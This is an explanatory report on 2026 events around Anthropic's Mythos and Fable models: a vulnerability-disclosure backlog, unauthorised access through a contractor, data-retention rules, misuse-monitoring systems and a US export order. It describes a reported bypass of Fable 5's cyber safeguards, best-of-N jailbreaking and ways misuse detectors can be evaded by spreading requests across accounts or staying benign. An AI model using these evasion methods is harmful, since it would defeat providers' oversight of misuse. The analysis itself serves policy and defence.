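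Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 its partners had fixed in total, which is the most important figure for the argument. It does publish such figures for open-source software, which it scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, records the May count, and Anthropic (2026) provides the November count.

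| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled but remained low. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of that first batch would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic normally waits 90 days before making a flaw public.

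The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the November reports without an independent check, so some of those flaws may not be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates from the November totals, and the May count may have included some of them. The figures cover all Claude models, so not all of the findings or the backlog come from Mythos Preview.

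The main obstacle is a shortage of people to check reports and write patches. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch, but this presumably counts only the bugs that maintainers have fixed, so it understates the real time. Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

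In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the May results. He found it strange that maintainers had patched so little, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of a flaw that anyone could still exploit. As a partial remedy, it publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders confirm later that nobody has altered the record. Outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real, so they still have to wait for the details.

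In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* also said that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms the model raised. The May update gives a partial answer. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real flaws, but only 62% as high or critical.

It is harder to tell how long the defenders' lead lasted. In a simulated cyberattack run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. A difference that small could easily be chance. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale through its API on 24 April, 17 days after the Glasswing announcement.

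However, GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, so its release did not give attackers the same freedom as defenders. Models with downloadable weights are a greater threat to defenders' head start. Transformer pointed to two that Chinese developers released in June, but acknowledged that neither had been shown to match Mythos Preview.

The head start therefore probably most helped companies with enough engineers to fix their own products. The backlog suggests that volunteer-run projects would have benefited more from money and people for patching than from a longer period of exclusive access. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that restricting models can draw attention and money away from repairing weak systems, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

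### Who chose, and who was left out

Anthropic decided which organisations to protect first. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have ordered Anthropic to hold the model back, and no government could have stopped a wide release. Schneier on Security says the company seemed to be trying to act responsibly, but objects that people who depend on a hospital or a power grid had no say in which organisations were protected first.

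The Internet Governance Project sees a related problem in Anthropic managing the disclosure of flaws its own model finds while also deciding who may use the model. Separate parties usually do these jobs when a company pays outside researchers to find bugs. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work. In 2021, researchers had proposed a similar neutral board to decide who gets a model early.

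By the end of April, the US government was trying to influence which organisations got access. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials opposed adding about 70 organisations. They had security concerns, and reportedly also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without hindering the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The government's opposition was a check on Anthropic's discretion, but the government also used the model and so had an interest in who else got access.

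Some of the clearest complaints came from European banking supervisors. *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (Canepa, 2026) reports that only some US banks had the model in late April. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, said that without access other banks could not test which of their weaknesses the model would find. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that the central bank's president, Joachim Nagel, wanted all relevant institutions to have access so that the programme would not distort competition.

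Liverton Security's *Project Glasswing and cybersecurity* relays Daniel Stenberg's criticism that important open-source projects were also missing. Stenberg maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and was not part of the programme.

Anthropic's best reply is that people outside the programme can benefit from it. A small hospital that runs Linux gets the same patches as a large bank. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* also argues that the programme gives maintainers security tools that previously only rich organisations could afford.

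This reply works for common software, as long as users install updates promptly. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview could turn a known Linux flaw into a working attack in under a day for less than $2,000. An organisation that takes weeks to update could therefore be in more danger until it does. The reply does not apply to software that a regional bank or a medical device maker wrote for itself. Schneier on Security said the model would probably be weaker on such unfamiliar code, but that an attacker with specialist knowledge could make up the difference.

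### The expansion to 150 more organisations

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The White House had reportedly opposed an expansion about half that size, but Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government in the preceding weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes new members in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. The countries included Germany, France, Japan and India, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

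The expansion partly addressed the complaint about missing sectors but did little for small organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, a scale that few regional banks would reach. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, roughly a thousand times the 200 or so organisations in the expanded group.

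A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its next Mythos model with safeguards for the general public. In October it moved Glasswing members into its Cyber Verification Program. Other security teams can apply to join, as they can with OpenAI's rival programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current successor at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price, but access is still limited to vetted organisations.

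### Unauthorised access on the day of the announcement

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Screenshots and a live demonstration also supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

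Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside contractor's environment. It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected Anthropic's own systems. It did not confirm the date or how much the group had used the model. The claim that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models comes from Bloomberg's source. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

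The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, so the incident is evidence about Anthropic's monitoring rather than evidence that the release caused harm. If Bloomberg's account is right, outsiders used a closely restricted model for two weeks and reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests would have had little to flag. To catch such users, a provider has to check who is sending the requests, even when the requests are harmless.

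The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) treats the incident as a failure of a contractor's security as much as of Anthropic's control over the model. A list of 50 customers leaves out the contractors who test a model and counts each customer once, however many of its staff can log in. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, as saying that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have the model, but gave no evidence beyond the leak itself.

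A short customer list still helps, because a provider can investigate 50 customers far more thoroughly than 50,000. But Anthropic's security requirements for new Glasswing members would not by themselves have prevented access through one of its own contractors. Each contractor, cloud platform and testing account needs its own access controls and monitoring, even if it is not on the customer list.

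## Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over keeping API customers' data

Anthropic could vet the members of Project Glasswing individually, but not everyone who wanted a similarly strong model. On 9 June 2026 it released its next model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of selected customers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology.

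When a request to Fable 5 touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic can block it and pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The user gets a notice. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), from the market research company Forrester, reports Anthropic's estimate that this happens in under 5% of sessions, including some where the request is harmless. Most users probably never ask about these subjects, so a biologist would have met the switch far more often than that. Anthropic later revised the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms substantially, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

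Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members, the US government and approved biology researchers. AWS (2026) describes it as the same model without the safety classifiers, but Forrester says Anthropic lifted the safeguards only in some areas, which is probably more accurate. Customers could not get the less restricted version by paying more, since both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

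Fable 5 reached subscribers, API customers and AWS customers on the same day, unlike OpenAI's coding models of the previous months. Anthropic soon shut both models down temporarily because of a US export order.

### The 30-day rule

With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that every prompt and output be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the model, even for customers with zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements. The rule covers Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six of them by November.

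The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already stored conversations on its personal plans, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for API data. The rule affected only organisations that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). They could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn retention on wherever they used Fable 5.

| How the customer reaches Claude | Older models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the June rule |
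|---|---|---|
| Personal plan, including Claude Code | Anthropic stores conversations under its consumer terms | No change |
| API, standard terms | Anthropic deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions | No change |
| API, with ZDR | Anthropic stores neither after answering | 30 days, at Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, with ZDR | No retention | 30 days, at the cloud company |
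| Claude Platform on AWS, with ZDR | No retention | 30 days, at Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry, with ZDR | No retention | 30 days, through a separate Azure subscription |

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise or its systems have flagged it. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

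How long OpenAI usually keeps data also depends on the channel. It normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days, as Anthropic does, but lets organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu choose the retention period.

OpenAI keeps some data even under ZDR. If a scan suggests that an image shows child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. ZDR also does not cover several API features. For example, files that customers upload through the files service remain until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date set by the customer. OpenAI may also hold encrypted intermediate calculations on its processors for up to 24 hours, which avoids repeating them when a customer sends the same text again.

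Anthropic had been considering the change for months, so the rule was not a reaction to anything customers did with Fable 5. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, records that staff sent leadership a report on data retention on 29 March, nine days before the company announced Mythos Preview. By 5 May, Anthropic had begun a "major project" on retention for certain future models.

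### Why checking single requests is not enough

Anthropic defends the rule by arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Spies and extortionists also split their work into small tasks.

An invented example shows how much a provider gains by looking at an account's history. Suppose 10,000 accounts send 100 requests each, and attackers control ten of them. A classifier flags 5% of the attackers' requests and 0.1% of the rest.

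| | Hostile | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10 | 9,990 |
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Expected flags | 50 | 999 |
| Accounts with three or more flags | about 9 | 1 or 2 |

Fewer than 5% of the flags point to an attacker, so a provider that banned accounts after one flag would ban hundreds of innocent customers. Counting flags by account works much better, because an attacker collects five on average and has an 88% chance of reaching three, while an innocent account's chance of reaching three is about 1 in 6,700.

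These figures depend on flags being independent, which is unrealistic because some people's ordinary work looks suspicious every day. If 100 of the innocent accounts belonged to security testers and the classifier flagged 3% of their requests, about 58 of the testers would reach three flags and outnumber the attackers on the list by more than six to one.

Attackers can also spread their requests across accounts. If they sent the same 1,000 requests from 100 accounts, only about one account would reach three flags.

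### What storing the text adds

A provider can do this counting without keeping any prompts, by deleting each conversation immediately and storing only the number of flags for each account. The example therefore supports monitoring customers over time but does not by itself justify keeping their text for 30 days.

Once an account has reached the threshold, someone who reads the flagged conversations may be able to tell a security tester from an attacker, which is impossible from a count of three alone. Forrester lists fewer false alarms among Anthropic's stated reasons for the rule.

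Stored text also lets a provider search earlier traffic. If investigators discover a new jailbreak on 20 June, they can check whether anyone used it in the previous weeks. A classifier's count from those weeks would include only what the classifier could recognise at the time.

The best argument for storing text is that it could help detect attacks made up of requests that no classifier flags. In the 2025 espionage campaign, each job looked legitimate by itself, so the flag count might have stayed at zero. A system that can read the jobs together has a chance of detecting the attack.

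Best-of-N jailbreaking is a weaker example, because hundreds of attempts at a forbidden request would probably produce many flags, and counting the flags would reveal the attack. The same is partly true of stolen API keys, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also gives as a reason for retention. A sudden change in the volume or origin of requests might expose a thief even if no one kept the text, although a careful thief could imitate the real customer's habits.

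Anthropic has not shown how much the rule achieved. In its September announcement, the company cites "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but does not say how many attacks it found only because it had kept ZDR customers' text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic also never argued for a 30-day period in particular. The company probably chose that period because its standard API terms already used it.

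### Resistance from business customers

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the data retention requirement prompted companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the new models, but does not describe Microsoft's limits in detail. Microsoft still sold Fable 5 to its own cloud customers through Foundry.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The DeepLearning.AI article says that many businesses also declined to use the model, but gives no number.

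Regulated companies had practical reasons to object. A bank or law firm that lets another company store its clients' data may have to notify those clients and change contracts. Rules may also restrict who can see privileged legal papers or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers would not have had clearance. Anthropic said the customers it consulted generally understood the security argument but found the retention rule difficult to work with.

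Stored data can also leak, or a court can demand it. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never stored their data.

Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike the rule, and that its business could suffer if rivals kept offering ZDR. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic did not impose a similar requirement on the latest Opus model, so customers with ZDR still had a fairly strong alternative.

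On 1 September Anthropic made a concession by allowing eligible customers to use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR for their own internal applications until a replacement system was ready. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still checked their requests. For everyone else, 30-day retention remained the default, although the headline of Willing's article says that Anthropic dropped the requirement.

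The concession makes it harder to believe that Anthropic needed to keep every customer's text. Anthropic may reasonably have judged that well-known companies using the model internally were a low risk. It may also have worried about losing them to OpenAI, which had promised less than two weeks earlier to keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. However, Anthropic had already spent months designing the replacement with large banks, so it was not only responding to OpenAI.

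### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's existing checks for zero data retention (ZDR) customers look at each interaction separately. PSP looks for patterns across related interactions and is meant to do so without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted PSP with Anthropic's policy.

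In the main version, the customer stores the text on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems scan the text, and if they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the customer's access.

The customer can check its own records. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can share the relevant text as part of an appeal. A law firm in that position might have to choose between keeping its access to the model and keeping a client's documents private. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false alarms.

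The August preview also describes an option in which OpenAI stores the encrypted text and the customer controls the keys. Under its API documentation, however, OpenAI can impose storage on its own servers. After written notice, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs. People do not review these logs unless the law requires it.

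Under a separate term called Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff can read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI's promise of ZDR for frontier models is therefore conditional. OpenAI makes exceptions to ZDR for particular customers, whereas Anthropic's June rule ended ZDR on its strongest models for everyone.

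OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's replacement system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), entered public beta on 23 November. It keeps the 30-day requirement but lets the customer hold the data. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), encrypted records that may include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning go to the customer's cloud account.

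Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of these records and creates a *Safety Case* if it finds a suspicious pattern. The case includes a harm category, a case status and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back. Anthropic also gets an alert, but it cannot read the transcripts.

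The customer's staff cannot read the encrypted safety records directly either. They presumably use the ID numbers to look up the conversations elsewhere, such as in the company's own logs.

Who runs the scans depends on the cloud platform. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays within its systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic provides the service free, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

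On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests through the Messages API, the standard way to send Claude a prompt. It does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions in Anthropic's hosted agent service. OpenAI's ZDR terms have similar gaps. Such gaps matter more as companies move from asking single questions to using long-running agents.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
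|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | The customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| What the developer learns | The category and severity of an alert | An alert and other metadata |
| Who reviews flagged text | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
| Status in early December 2026 | Rolling out since September | Public beta; Microsoft Foundry still to come |

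Both systems preserve some benefits of stored text. Software can still read many requests together, and it may be able to search earlier traffic for a new kind of attack. But the developer's investigators can no longer read the conversations unless the customer shares them.

That is a reasonable trade when the customer is the victim, for example because a thief has stolen its key or an agent has exceeded its instructions. A bank's security team wants to stop such activity and knows better than Anthropic what the bank's engineers normally do. But if the customer is the attacker, the alert warns them. Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible organisations, which should keep out most front companies, and both developers can still act on the alerts they receive.

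Anthropic caught the companies that were copying Claude by comparing prompts across hundreds of accounts. If each customer's text is stored separately under separate keys, the software may be unable to make such comparisons, and attacks that involve several customers may be harder to find. Neither announcement says whether the software can compare prompts across customers.

### What outsiders cannot yet check

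To scan encrypted text, software has to decrypt it first. The DeepLearning.AI article therefore distinguishes between promising that a company's employees cannot see the data and promising that its systems cannot. PSP and EFS promise only the first. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to decide what is unsafe. It was also unclear whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

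OpenAI has since produced a technical paper on PSP, but this is the company's own description of its system, not an audit. The announcements of PSP and EFS give no detection or false-alarm rates, so customers cannot tell how many alerts their security teams will need to investigate. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, and Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested it privately. Their involvement is good evidence that large companies find the arrangement acceptable, but little evidence of how many attacks the system catches.

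OpenAI is also testing a system called Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. It uses *confidential computing*, which runs the calculation in an isolated part of the hardware with access controls that outsiders can verify. By late November, only a small group of companies had access.

Sai Deep Tetali leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure. The abstract of Tetali's conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are a problem because safety classifiers need frequent changes to keep up with new attacks, but a customer who has verified one version of the software has no guarantee about the next.

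## The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell the company that it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users this requirement covered, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Most customers could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

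The official steps are well documented. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Journalists have quoted the two letters that followed, and Anthropic described its own steps in public statements. Accounts of the private talks are less certain because they come mostly from unnamed people on each side.

### From the order to its withdrawal

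| Date | Step | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | First Commerce letter | Anthropic needs a licence to provide either model to any other country or any foreign person, including its own staff |
| 12 June | Anthropic's shutdown | Both models off for all customers; other Claude models unaffected |
| 26 June | Second letter | No licence needed to give Mythos 5 to listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff; Fable 5 still restricted |
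| 30 June | Third letter | No licence needed for either model; Commerce may restore the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5's return | Available worldwide through Anthropic's own channels, with a stricter cyber classifier |

In his first letter, which had no end date, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the letter's arrival time as 5:21 p.m. in Washington. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

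Two weeks later, Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 probably returned first, despite its weaker safeguards, because the government could approve its few users by name.

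The controls ended after Anthropic made three commitments. According to a letter seen by Reuters, it agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

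Anthropic restored Fable 5 first in the Claude app, Claude Code, Cowork and its own API. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised customers of the three big cloud platforms only that the company would restore access as quickly as possible. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other Glasswing members could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

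### Why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality

Export law defines a foreign person by legal status, regardless of location. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and organisations incorporated abroad. A French engineer in the US on a work visa is therefore a foreign person until they get a green card. An AI company can block requests from a particular country, but *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, by privacypointers, points out that the company cannot tell whether a developer in Texas is a citizen or a visa holder.

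None of the channels normally records this status.

| Channel | What identity data exists | What a check would require |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app, or Claude Code with a subscription | An email address, often a payment card and a rough location | Proof of citizenship or permanent residence from every user |
| API key | The customer's account and billing details | Proof of where the customer is incorporated, and checks on everyone who uses the key |
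| Cloud platform | The customer's account with the cloud company | The same checks, carried out through the cloud company |
| A customer's own product | Whatever the customer collects; the developer may get only a code for each end user | Checks by the customer on all its end users |

Anthropic verifies some users' identities, but its existing check does not reliably show whether someone is a US citizen or green card holder. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for a photo ID, and sometimes a selfie, in a few situations. It accepts passports, national identity cards and driving licences from most countries. A US driving licence does not prove citizenship, because states also issue licences to foreign residents, and a French passport does not show whether its holder has a green card. Anthropic would have needed to request different documents and check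 them for users of a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Checking users is harder with the API, because they are often not Anthropic's own customers. The code-review start-up with 10,000 users would have had to collect papers from all of them or switch to another model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the duty could also cover internal tools, autonomous agents and any software that sends requests to the model automatically. If a script runs Fable 5 every night on code written by staff in three countries and emails them the results, foreign staff are using the model indirectly, even though nobody has logged in to Claude.

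Employers are better placed to do such checks, since US companies must confirm that new employees are allowed to work. Even so, Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that global law firms might have to base access to tools on citizenship rather than role.

Anthropic blamed timing as well as missing data, because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". With several months' notice, it could probably have offered Fable 5 to people who proved their status, though far fewer would have used it. The second letter replaced the nationality test with a list of organisations, which Anthropic could apply through its customer accounts. The foreign staff of approved organisations needed no separate check.

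### Does answering a prompt count as exporting a model?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to tell one company, privately and without first consulting the public, that it immediately needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign person in the world.

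Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the models' reported cyber abilities give some factual support for that risk, but finds no precedent for using the second power to restrict people of every nationality.

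The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on *deemed exports*, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person on US soil as an export to that person's home country. The legal dispute is about whether a model "releases" anything when it answers a prompt. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

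- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but users of the app or API never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, possibly including researchers needed to fix the safeguards.
- **The outputs.** The rules cover information that is necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. However, Lutnick's letter names the models rather than any type of answer, and most answers have nothing to do with attacks.
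- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted in practice, and it has the weakest support in earlier policy. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code.

Congress also seems to have thought that Commerce lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

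The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will argue that access can amount to a release because it makes distillation possible. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule excludes that version.

The campaigns to copy Claude show that this risk is real, but they took a huge number of requests. The risk is therefore a much better reason to act against suspicious bulk users than to ban an accountant in Canada from asking a single question.

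On 15 June, before the order's text was public, Rozenshtein thought it had a "facially plausible" legal framework. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought it was on "very shaky legal ground" (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Bullock argued that the powers Lutnick cited were never meant for publicly accessible AI systems.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Whether Commerce exceeded its powers therefore remains an open question.

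### The reported way round Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic has confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models.

The government has published no technical evidence, so its case comes mostly from officials' comments. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

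Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the bypass worked only in a narrow set of cases. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little capability.

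Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, gave the result some independent support. She read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her, and thought the government's reaction was "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 security executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

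The government could still reasonably worry that one bypass meant others would follow. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, though nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by 30 June. But the same worry applies to other companies' models, and an official told Axios that the administration did not see those as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

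Anthropic addressed the flaw with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the testers did rate the old safeguards that highly, it is hard to see why the flaw required a worldwide ban, but their view is known only through Anthropic.

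### What press accounts add

The press accounts disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the flaw on a scheduled White House call on 11 June and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Sacks, as reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official as describing "begging them for hours".

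An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. on 12 June and was given 90 minutes to take the models down but no details of the threat. In both versions, the government asked for a withdrawal before it sent the letter.

Distrust over Project Glasswing may also have contributed. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos access, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report may have prompted the order without being its only cause.

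Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, denied that Jassy had caused the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed it, but said no such review was required.

### Arguments for and against the order

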